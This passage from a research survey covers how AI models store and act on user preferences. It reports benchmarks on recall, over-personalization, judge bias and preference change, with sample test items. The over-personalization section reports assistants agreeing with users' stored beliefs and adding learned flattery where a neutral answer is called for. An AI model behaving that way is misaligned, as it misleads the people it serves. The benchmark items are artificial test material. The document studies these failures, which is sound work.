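| Retrieval memory | Past conversations | About 120 KB of text for 80 passages, plus their vectors | A search and a longer prompt | Yes, though it may be long | Yes, if the system also removes facts derived from it |
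| Adapter (OPPU) | Dozens to hundreds of past items | About 8 MB | None if merged, some if many users share the model | No | Only by retraining |
| Steering (PAD) | A description, converted into weights | About 8 KB | Answers take 2 to 3 times as long | The description, but not the weights | Yes, by editing the description |

A builder who expects preferences to change has good reason to store them as text, because the user can spot an outdated sentence and fix it in seconds. An adapter, which stores preferences as numbers, makes more sense for stable habits that are hard to put into words, such as a writing style. It also allows more privacy, because a user who runs the model on their own computer can keep both the history and the adapter there. Storage space hardly matters for this choice, since even the adapter is smaller than many phone videos.

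### Whether models act on what they have stored

Storing preferences as text works only if the model uses the text. Feng and colleagues tested this with 1,000 preferences from 50 simulated users. Each preference appeared once in the user's history, and they then gave the system two separate tests. The Know test asked about the preference directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The Act test made a request that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference. A system passed the Act test if GPT-5 judged that its answer took the preference into account more than the same model's answer with no history.

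They repeated this with three versions of each history. In the first, the user stated the preference directly. In the second, the user mentioned it in passing during another task, and in the third, the user only implied it through what they did and asked about.

| System | Recalled when stated directly | Recalled when mentioned in passing | Recalled when implied | Share of recalled preferences acted on |
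|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, whole history in the prompt | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o mini with Mem0 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% | About two-thirds |

Even the best system failed to act on about a third of the preferences it could recall. The histories were about 30,000 tokens long and fit easily into the prompts of all these models, so lack of space can't explain the failures. The true rates of acting on preferences may be somewhat lower than the measured ones, since systems sometimes pass the Act test by luck. A memory system called Zep recalled only 2.3% of the preferences mentioned in passing, yet it passed 10.8% of the Act tests for them.

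Mem0 more than tripled the rate for GPT-4o mini. To find out why it still failed, Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. Giving the model the original conversation fixed 30.7% of them, which suggests that the search had missed it. Stating the preference in one plain sentence fixed another 53.0%, and the remaining 16.2% failed even then. A different prompt would have fixed some of these cases by chance, and GPT-4o mini is a weak model, so the exact split may not apply elsewhere. But the results favour storing preferences as plain sentences rather than as transcripts that the model has to interpret each time.

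Health information deserves particular care. GPT-4o acted on only 15.5% of the health preferences it recalled, compared with 34.4% of neutral ones, such as a fondness for quiet mornings with tea. Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on 71.3% of health preferences and 57.1% of neutral ones, but it could report only 21.6% of the health conditions that users had mentioned in passing. If a user asks for help polishing an email that mentions their allergy, the assistant may therefore fail to recall the allergy when it matters later.

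Guo and colleagues studied the effect of distance with RealPref, a benchmark of 100 simulated users with 1,300 preferences and histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. GPT-5 followed preferences less well as the history grew. With the total length held at 142,000 tokens, it also did worse when most of the unrelated conversation came after the preference instead of around it. A preference stated long ago is thus less likely to be followed, even if nothing has replaced it. People who read only the relevant conversations picked the matching answer 96% to 98% of the time, so the clues were clear enough.

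Many of the failures seem to happen because the model doesn't use the user's preferences, rather than because it can't find them. Guo and colleagues added one sentence asking the model to recall the preferences and follow them. At 142,000 tokens, this reminder helped GPT-5 about as much as worked examples or retrieved passages did, and added only 35 tokens to the prompt. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped more than the reminder. A developer could try such a reminder before more complex methods, though a model that recalls preferences at every turn may also bring them up where they don't belong.

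RealPref also shows that multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a model uses preferences. Given four answers and no user history, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the right one 56.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong answers often all contain it, so the right one stands out. Open-ended answers avoid this problem, but another model has to grade them. Both benchmarks use simulated users and model judges. The models tested are also older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

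### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The main commercial assistants store memories largely as text. ChatGPT has had two kinds of memory since April 2025. Saved memories are short notes, such as a dietary restriction, that users can list and delete individually. The second kind draws on past chats. In the 2025 design, users could turn this off but could not see a full list of what ChatGPT had picked up. OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory in June 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

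Claude writes a summary of what it has learned from a user's chats. Anthropic introduced this for business customers in September 2025 and for individual subscribers a month later. The user can read and edit the summary, and Claude keeps a separate one for each project. This partly handles context switches, because a preference for terse answers in a work project doesn't carry over to a private one. In February 2025, Google let paying Gemini subscribers have the assistant recall past chats. In August it added automatic personalization based on past chats, on by default. Gemini also follows instructions that users write themselves. All three products have a temporary mode that keeps a chat out of memory.

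Users can also move some of this information between assistants. In March 2026, Google released a tool for importing memories into Gemini from other assistants. Anthropic already had a simple method for Claude: users ask another assistant to write out what it has stored, then paste the result into Claude. These transfers work because the memories are text. An adapter trained for one company's model would be useless in another's, because the weight matrices have different values and often different shapes.

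Deleting a stored preference is harder than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish deleting a memory from forgetting it, which makes the memory less likely to come up but leaves it stored. Some research systems keep every old version so that people can audit the changes. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone. ChatGPT's 2025 design had this problem, since deleting a chat did not delete the memories saved from it, and the user had to remove both.

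Under European data protection law, people have rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, and in some cases to take it elsewhere. Memory raises several questions about how far these rights reach:

- **Inferences.** An assistant may infer an illness that the user never mentioned. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if it reveals such things indirectly, so a company may need explicit consent to store an inference like this.
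- **Portability.** The right to move data covers what a person provided. European regulators' guidance excludes what a company inferred from it, so a user may be entitled to a copy of their chats in a reusable form but not of the profile built from them.
- **Other people.** A user who asks for advice about a sister's depression puts the sister's health into the memory without her agreement.
- **Erasure from weights.** A company that trains an adapter on someone's messages can't remove one message from it without retraining, and may have to delete the whole adapter to honour a request.

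Courts can also override a user's choice to delete chats. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order applied to new chats until that September. A memory profile makes this exposure worse because it puts on one page what someone would otherwise have to piece together from years of conversations.

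## Checking whether users prefer the personalized answer

An assistant can recall a user's preferences, act on them and still write an answer that the user likes less. The Act test that Feng and colleagues used can't detect this, because it counts any answer that takes the stored preference into account as a success. Researchers call it over-personalization when an assistant uses stored information about a user in a way that makes the answer worse for that user.

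### People judging answers based on their own memories

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study that included the three-day repeat test. Its 87 participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that produced a profile of them and a list of their recent requests, then added events from the past month. For each request, the researchers retrieved nine of the person's memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answer twice, once with the memories and once without. The participant saw the two unlabeled answers side by side and chose the one they would prefer to receive. The researchers had 821 judgments after removing incomplete and careless work.

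The experiment used three sets of instructions. The ordinary set called for using memories where relevant. The conservative set allowed a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer, and the aggressive set required the model to look for connections to the user's life in every request.

| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
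| Conservative instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

If each set of instructions got about a third of the judgments, the gap between the first two columns has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the conservative and ordinary results are compatible with memory making no difference on average. Only the 15-point gap under aggressive instructions exceeds that margin, and the true margin is wider because each person gave several judgments.

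Memory seems to have helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 a little and hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro a lot. But this breakdown is only a rough guide, because no weighted average of the three models' rows matches the overall row for ordinary instructions. In the overall row, 19.4% of comparisons are ties and people prefer the answer with memory in 38.7%. Any weighted average with that share of ties would put the preference for memory at 42% or more.

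The researchers prepared 100 candidate pairs of answers for each person, and a language model picked the 15 in which memory made the most substantial difference. On everyday requests, the two answers would probably be more alike and ties more common. The selection could have shifted preferences either way, since memory may greatly improve an answer or make it seriously intrusive.

One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. Without memory, the model had to ask what "them" meant, but with memory it guessed a Spider-Man trilogy and suggested watching one film per evening. The user slightly preferred the answer with memory. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The plan made with memory put the main session at noon, the user's most productive time, but the user rated the plan made without memory "much better". That plan was also more detailed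 and covered the following morning, so the use of memory may not explain the rating.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found something similar with a different design. The researchers took real users' conversations from a public dataset and had five models write answers using facts about those users that annotators had judged relevant. Three annotators then compared these answers with generic ones, and rated 54.6% of the personalized answers as no better than the generic ones. The equivalent figure for ordinary instructions in the 87-person study is 61.3%, counting ties. The annotators were judging for strangers, so their ratings are weaker evidence of what the users would have liked.

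### Automatic judges overrate personalization

Asking users is slow, so developers often have a language model judge the answers instead. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests such judges on the 291 pairs where the participant called one answer "much better". The judges saw the request, both answers and the retrieved memories, except where the table shows otherwise.

| Method | Picked the answer with memory | Agreed with the user |
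|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | 45.0% | – |
| Always picking the answer without memory | 0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 67.2% | about 58% |
| GPT-5.2 with written criteria | not reported | 59.6% |
| Skywork, an existing reward model | 81.1% | 52.9% |
| Skywork without access to the memories | 19.6% | 58.8% |
| Reward model trained on users' judgments | not reported | 72.8% |

GPT-5.2, used as a judge, preferred the answer with memory in two comparisons out of three, but users more often preferred the answer without it. The judge's stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong, averaging 77 and 74 out of 100 respectively. Hiding the memories from Skywork reversed its bias but didn't make it much more accurate, so its choices depended heavily on whether it could match the answer to the memories.

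Part of the explanation may be that some model judges give higher ratings to answers that are visibly personalized. Zhang and colleagues compared answers that openly mention a fact about the user ("Given your interest in machine learning...") with answers that don't. Several open-weight judges rated the answers with such mentions higher, while the annotators rated both kinds about the same. Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own answers also tended to favor them more as judges, though with only five models this could be a coincidence.

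The best judge's ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with the annotators' ratings, while the annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with one another. When people disagree this much about what suits a stranger, no judge can match all of them, which is another reason to ask the person concerned.

Information about a user is not enough by itself for a language model to predict that user's satisfaction. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalized research tools with real users, tested four language models as judges, giving each one data about the user and six examples to learn from. None predicted users' satisfaction better than always guessing the more common answer.

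### A reward model for the use of memory

The reward model that reached 72.8% in the 87-person study judges answers on a short list of features. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They showed a language model ten pairs of answers, with the memories and the participant's choice, and asked for ten criteria that could explain the choices. They did this five times with different examples.
2. The language model merged the roughly 50 suggestions into a list of about 12 features. Three concern memory, and the rest concern things like length, headings and whether the answer ends with a clear next step.
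3. They scored every pair on each feature, using simple counts for some and a language model's ratings for others. Most of the scores measure how far the answer with memory differs from the other one.
4. They fitted one weight per feature by logistic regression, so that P(user prefers the answer with memory) = sigmoid(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂), where x₁ to x₁₂ are the feature scores and b is a constant.

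This is the same kind of formula that PReF uses, except that all users share the weights. The only personal information is in the memories. The model therefore predicts how people in general want an assistant to use memory, and it can't represent the difference between a user who enjoys personal references and one who dislikes them.

The two largest weights are for headings and length, which are unrelated to memory. If the answers are otherwise evenly matched, the answer with memory has a 66% chance of winning when it has one standard deviation more headings, and a 64% chance when it has a similar advantage in length. Having memories that are more relevant to the request gives it a 60% chance, while making more unwarranted assumptions about the user lowers its chance to 45%.

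The researchers always tested the model by predicting the choices of participants it had not been trained on. Accuracy was 62.5% with the three memory features alone, 67.0% with the other nine, and 72.8% with all twelve.

Some of this accuracy may come from recognizing which model wrote the answers. In the strong-preference pairs, most participants preferred the answer without memory when Gemini wrote the answers, and the one with memory when Claude or GPT did. A rule based only on which model wrote the answers would have been right 64.3% of the time. The trained model beat that rule by about 8 points, and the best automatic judge by 13. Most of its advantage over the rule came from GPT-5.2's answers, where it scored 66.0% and the rule scored 51.8%. On Claude's answers, it got three more pairs right than the rule did, out of 45.

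### Deciding whether a preference applies

A preference can be current but irrelevant to a particular request. Zhang and colleagues gave annotators and models a request and a list of facts about a user, and asked which facts should affect the answer. The annotators each marked about 20% of the facts, while the models marked 40% to 60%. One small model marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question, because the answer could draw connections to creative work. Training that model on the annotators' decisions raised the share of its selections that they agreed with from 27% to 61%, but it then found only 67% of the facts they considered relevant, down from 94%.

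*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep a user's chat preferences out of formal messages. The researchers gave ten invented users about 152 stored facts each, including five preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis, bold text or a nickname. The models wrote messages to 39 recipients, such as a tax officer or a landlord. Three annotators decided in advance which preferences suited each message. For example, bold text might suit a message to the tax office, but jokes would not. The researchers dropped any case on which the annotators disagreed.

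The researchers measured how often models applied unsuitable preferences, which should be rare, and suitable ones, which should be common. They then repeated the test with two extra sentences telling the model to include only preferences appropriate for the task and suppress the others:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with extra instruction | Suitable, with extra instruction |
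|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

Without the extra instruction, Gemini 3 Pro barely distinguished between the two kinds. One model began a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The default prompt may have contributed to the problem, since it included the instruction that the stored information "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Yoon and colleagues stress that the extra instruction doesn't fully solve the problem, but its two sentences removed most of the errors for two of the four models while lowering suitable use by 3 or 4 points.

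That test relies on widely known norms. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), whether to use a preference depends on details of the situation. Each of its 1,227 pairs has one stored preference, one request and two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of the situations. For example, a user who likes mouth-numbingly spicy food asks what to order at a noodle place. In the first situation, the user is eating alone, and in the second, they are sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

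In one version of the test, models choose among four replies: one that follows the preference, one that departs from it and acknowledges it, one that departs from it without comment, and one about something else. A model passes a pair of situations only if it follows the preference in the first and chooses either kind of departure in the second, so random choices would pass 12.5% of pairs. In the other version, models write their own answers, which a language model judges.

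| Model | Passed when choosing a reply | Passed when writing an answer | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended ordinary drip coffee, but its own written answer was to skip the urn and walk to another coffee shop later.

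The scoring probably exaggerates the large gap between choosing an answer and writing one. In the noodle example, one of the acceptable replies for the shared bowl is a medium-hot dish with the chili oil kept separate. If a model wrote that answer itself, the judge could count it as still relying on the preference, which would fail the pair. The scoring also excludes answers that cover both possibilities, such as "choose X if you're alone and Y if you have company", though users might find them helpful. Lu and colleagues did not compare the judge's verdicts on written answers with people's.

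A perfect score on the multiple-choice version may not be possible either. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs, more than half of which the researchers had already revised. Both agreed with the intended answer key for 180 pairs, but for only 157 did both accept the reply that followed the preference in the situation where the preference was supposed to apply.

An instruction explaining that a true preference may not apply raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%, but it changed the rates of the four other models tested by less than 5 points. The instruction in BenchPreS may have worked better because it only had to remind models of a convention they had already learned, such as leaving jokes out of a letter to the tax office. In PairPref, a model has to infer what the hiccups imply.

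### Kinds of over-personalization

Two benchmarks together cover four ways an assistant can use memory badly. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test questions for 20 invented users, based on long simulated conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 combinations of a question and a set of memories.

**Irrelevance.** The assistant brings in personal details that have nothing to do with the question. In one OP-Bench example, a user who likes cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Other questions only seem related to the user's details. For example, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging should recover, and the answer shouldn't be about basketball. On the clearly unrelated questions, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval, and 38 to 48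 with three more elaborate memory systems. All four systems tend to retrieve stored details even when none are relevant.

One problem is repetition, where the assistant reuses the same few facts in answers to different questions. Hu and colleagues measure the variety of answers as 1 minus their average similarity, and GPT-4o mini's score fell from 72 without memory to between 54 and 63 with it. Some of that fall is harmless, since answers that follow one person's stable preferences should resemble each other more than generic answers do.

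An assistant's memories from one area of a user's life, such as schooling, can distort its answer about another, such as health. In some cases, the assistant applies the user's circumstances to someone else the user is asking about. The median model in PersistBench failed 53% of the tests for this problem, with a range from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3.

Storing a user's beliefs leads the assistant to agree with them when the question calls for a neutral answer. This adds to any flattery the model has learned from user feedback. In OP-Bench, an engineer at an electric car company asks whether everyone should switch to electric cars immediately, "since electric cars produce zero emissions in all cases". Other questions refer to conversations that never happened, and the assistant should say that it has no record of them. In PersistBench, the median failure rate was 98%, and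 even GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the time.

These rates don't show how often the failures happen in ordinary use, because both groups selected questions that cause them. Pulipaka and colleagues searched automatically for combinations that made models fail, while Hu and colleagues kept a question only if reviewers found the answer with memory inappropriate. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the memories between leakage questions, the failure rate fell by a factor of 2 to 12.

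PersistBench also counts a leakage or agreement test as failed if any of three answers is bad, so a model that fails 53% of tests gives a bad answer between 22% and 53% of the time. The rate is 22% if all questions are equally likely to get a bad answer, and 53% if the model always fails on some questions and never on others. For the 98% figure, the range is about 72% to 98%.

The benchmarks are more useful for comparing remedies. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving the model only memories whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut leakage from 50% to 0% and undue agreement from 88% to 14%. But failures on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter worked mainly by switching memory off. Having a language model choose the memories cut leakage from 50% to 31% and raised failures on questions that needed memory from 19%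 to 27%, but it hardly affected undue agreement. A developer who measures only recall or only over-personalization will miss this trade-off.

### A test procedure

These results suggest a way for a developer to find out whether personalization is working:

1. **Compare against an answer without personalization.** The same model should answer the same request with and without the user's profile. A third answer, written with a stranger's profile, helps to show whether a gain depends on knowing this user. The developer should also record length and headings, which may explain a preference that has nothing to do with memory.
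2. **Use ordinary requests.** A random sample of a user's real requests shows how often personalization matters. A second set, chosen because memory changes the answer a great deal, is useful for finding failures, but the developer should report its results separately.
3. **Let the person concerned judge.** Users should see the answers in random order, without labels, and be able to say that they are about the same. An automatic judge can take over routine checks if it agrees with users on a sample of these comparisons and picks the personalized answer about as often as they do. The developer should repeat that check whenever the model writing the answers changes.
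4. **Repeat some comparisons after a few days.** The repeats show how much of the disagreement between a judge and a user is the user's own inconsistency. With 100 repeats, the agreement rate has a margin of error of about 9 points.
5. **Report results per user as well as the average.** If personalized answers win half of all comparisons, users may be indifferent or divided, for example with half choosing them 80% of the time and half 20%. With 20 comparisons per user, the standard deviation of users' win rates would be about 11 points if they were indifferent and 31 if they were divided in this way. The 87-person study has only about nine judgments per person, which is too few to say much about any one participant but enough to estimate this spread.

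Per-user results can also guide how much to personalize for each user. Someone with no real preference would choose the plain answer in 15 or more of 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time, so a user who does this would probably be better off with less personalization, even if users on average prefer the personalized answer.

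## Testing whether an assistant notices that a preference has changed

An assistant that recommends a steakhouse to someone who has become vegetarian may have forgotten what the user said about the change, or it may have the whole history available and still act on the old preference. Better search or a longer prompt might fix forgetting but won't fix a failure to update, and may make it worse by adding more evidence for the old preference.

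Real conversations rarely come with a record of when a user's preference changed or why. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Amazon reviews that real people wrote over many years, but dated reviews alone can't show why a customer's ratings changed. Most researchers therefore simulate users whose preferences they change themselves, so they know the right answer.

### How HorizonBench works

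*HorizonBench*, whose 13-week survey measured how real people's preferences change, is mainly a test of this kind. The version of 19 November 2026 works as follows:

1. A program gives each of 360 simulated users a set of preferences, with links between related ones, such as diet and choice of restaurant.
2. The program adds life events over six months. Each has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate based on the survey. When a change is due, a language model writes an event that could plausibly cause it and picks clearly different new values for two to five linked preferences.
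3. Language models write the user's conversations with an assistant, based on the preferences the user holds on each date. One short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences. Later conversations sometimes reveal them.
4. The user makes a request, and the model being tested picks the most suitable of five replies. One reply fits the current preference. If the preference has changed and the user had expressed the old one, another reply fits the old one.

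The histories average about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. There are 4,245 questions, and 59% of them concern a preference that has changed.

One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a traditional Asian restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, Chen talks to the assistant about a breakup and asks for more stories. The assistant offers an image of artisans patiently restoring a temple mural, and Chen asks it to keep to that style next time. In October, a fire damages the restaurant, and the community helps rebuild it. In November, Chen wins a national heritage award. By then, the program has changed Chen's preferred form of emotional support from stories to step-by-step plans.

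In December, Chen is about to debate a rezoning vote on live radio and asks for "a confidence jolt". The five replies are a story about walking to City Hall at dawn, a three-step plan for the debate, some questions to reflect on, a list of quick tips, and a few sympathetic words. The plan is the correct answer, and the story fits Chen's old preference.

This example could also be a context switch. Chen asked for stories after a breakup, and many people would want a story when they are grieving and a plan before a debate. The answer key treats the plan as a lasting replacement because the program defined it that way. A model that treated both preferences as still valid, each in its own situation, would pick the right reply without detecting any change.

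### What the models got wrong

The researchers gave 25 models the full histories. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% of its answers correct, and the average was 26.3%. All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the reply that matched the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

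These differences are consistent but small. The average model wrongly answers about 75 of every 100 questions about changed preferences. In about 22 of those errors it chooses the old preference, only three more than if the errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. Models do nearly as badly on preferences that never changed, so failure to update can't explain most of the errors.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the relevant conversations: those that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the event, and any that later expressed the new preference. This reduced the typical history from about 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, they also added one sentence in which the user stated the change outright. They tested two newer models:

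| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing everything except the evidence from a long history didn't help, but stating the change added 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19). This suggests that both models found the evidence but didn't infer from it that the preference had changed.

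The case is stronger for GPT-6 Astra. As a control, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox to 195 of the questions. This left GPT-6 Astra's score almost unchanged but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, nearly half the gain from stating the change on the same questions. The information itself may therefore have added only about 6 points to Gemini 4 Argon's score.

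GPT-6 Astra also chose the wrong reply about half the time after the user had stated the new preference. Neither forgetting nor a failure to infer the change can explain these errors. Unclear replies may explain some of them, since the two models identified the preference a reply was meant to express only about 82% of the time when they saw one reply at a time. The rest looks like the gap that Feng and colleagues found between recalling a preference and acting on it.

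The models also did not reliably use a new preference once the user had shown it. In 91 of the 200 histories, the user expressed the new preference in a later conversation. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 35.2% of the questions about these histories and 20.2% of the questions where the event was the only clue. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.9% and 51.4%, respectively.

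### Why search misses the life event

Many assistants search a user's history instead of reading all of it. The researchers simulated this by giving five of the models only ten turns from each history, chosen by keyword search, similarity of meaning or recency. Every method lowered every model's accuracy. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40.3% and 42.8%, depending on the method. The share of the models' wrong answers that reflected the old preference rose from about 30% to between 37% and 47%.

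Chen's request for a confidence jolt has little in common with a conversation about a fire or an award, and probably more with the September conversation about feeling low. A similarity search is therefore likely to retrieve the old preference but not the event that ended it. Keyword search found the conversation about the event for only 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% expected from picking the same number of turns at random. As *PACMI* (2026) notes, an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to a request, so relevance alone can't filter it out.

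Writing memories as conversations arrive avoids this problem, but it didn't help much. With Mem0, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% on changed preferences, compared with 19.3% when it read the full history. The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon take notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why, but a model can only record the changes it notices. Answering from their own notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0%, both worse than when they read the conversations directly.

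### How far to trust the scores

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because of how the researchers selected the questions. They showed each candidate question to five models that could see some of the conversations but not the full history, and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This left 4,245 of the 45,006 candidates. The filter removes questions that a model can answer by common sense, but it also leaves a larger share of questions where common sense suggests a wrong reply. That is how ten of the 25 models could score below 20%, the rate for random guessing. GPT-5 scored only 15.4% even on preferences that had not changed.

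Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7% with a looser filter that required only three of the five models to be wrong. Its 52.8% on the main test therefore doesn't mean that it would act on the wrong preference in half of real conversations.

The excess of old-preference errors also depends on which language model wrote the questions:

| Model that wrote the questions | Questions | Wrong answers that chose the old preference | Drop in accuracy on changed preferences |
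|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% | 2.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% | 2.5 points |

Without o3's questions, the excess would almost disappear. The drop in accuracy is much more consistent, so *HorizonBench* gives better evidence that changed preferences are harder for models than that models tend to choose old ones. The old preference did account for a much larger share of wrong answers in two variants of the test, 54.3% with the looser filter and 47.7% when the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks. But these variants used different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 29.2%.

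For the test to be fair, the new preference also has to follow from the event. The researchers checked this with 60 questions. Three annotators read the user's profile, the old preference and what the user said about the event, then picked the user's new preference from five options. The majority chose the intended one in 86.7% of cases, and all three did in 70%. Even when the event was the only clue, the majority was right in 83.3%.

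The clues are therefore usually clear enough for a person who has been shown where to look. The annotators had an easier task than the models, since they didn't have to find the event or realize that it mattered to this preference. Their agreement also doesn't show that real people change in these ways. A language model invented each event to explain a change, so the events probably explain the changes more neatly than they would in real life.

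### Other kinds of change

Other benchmarks test different kinds of change, and some of them are easier to notice.

In PersonaMem, the simulated user states the change and often gives the reason. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who likes pizza, discovers a gluten allergy and later asks for food recommendations. The model chooses among four replies, and the wrong ones reflect outdated or irrelevant information. The best models of early 2025 scored about 52%. Remembering a change was evidently easier than acting on it, since accuracy averaged over 15 models was 72% on questions about why a preference had changed but only 43% on recommendations that had to fit the current one.

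*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made the evidence of users' preferences less direct. Its 1,000 simulated users mostly reveal preferences in passing, for example in an email they want help with. Some preferences change, and sometimes a user asks the assistant to forget one. Leading models scored 37% to 48% and were less accurate on preferences that had changed. A small model trained to keep a short written memory reached 55%.

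Memora covers periods from a week to three months, in which simulated users add, revise and withdraw preferences many times. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, score each answer by

share of current facts used − λ × share of outdated facts used,

where λ is the number of outdated facts to avoid divided by the number of all facts checked, and a negative score counts as zero. Suppose a good recommendation should reflect three current preferences and avoid one old one. An answer that reflects all four scores 1 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.75. The penalty is mild in this case, even though a single outdated preference can ruin a recommendation.

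GPT-5.2 had the best score on recommendations over three months, at 53.4 out of 100. Uddin and colleagues also read a sample of 25 wrong recommendations from the best memory system to separate forgetting from failure to update. They attributed 16 to outdated memories that the system should have dropped and 7 to preferences it had only partly retrieved. In one case, a user moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the system suggested a historical biography. The sample is small, but these users had stated their changes, so assistants can fail to update even when they don't have to infer that a preference has changed.

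STALE is the closest to *HorizonBench*, because the user never says that the old information is out of date. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 cases in two groups. In one group, new information replaces the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other, a change has a knock-on effect. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg. They then test each case with three requests. The best model without a memory system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall:

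| Request | Example | Same fact replaced | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old fact | Since the user cycles every day, plan the bike's maintenance | 30% | 14% |
| Mentions neither | Suggest a commute plan for this week | 71% | 55% |

When asked directly, the model often said that the old fact no longer held, but it accepted the fact when a request assumed it. Some of these failures are debatable. If a user who had broken a leg now says that they cycle every day, an assistant could reasonably believe them, because the statement is newer than the injury. In another case, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but they could be on holiday.

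Much of STALE tests whether a model keeps up with a user's circumstances rather than their tastes. A broken leg, for example, stops someone from cycling for a while without changing how much they like it.

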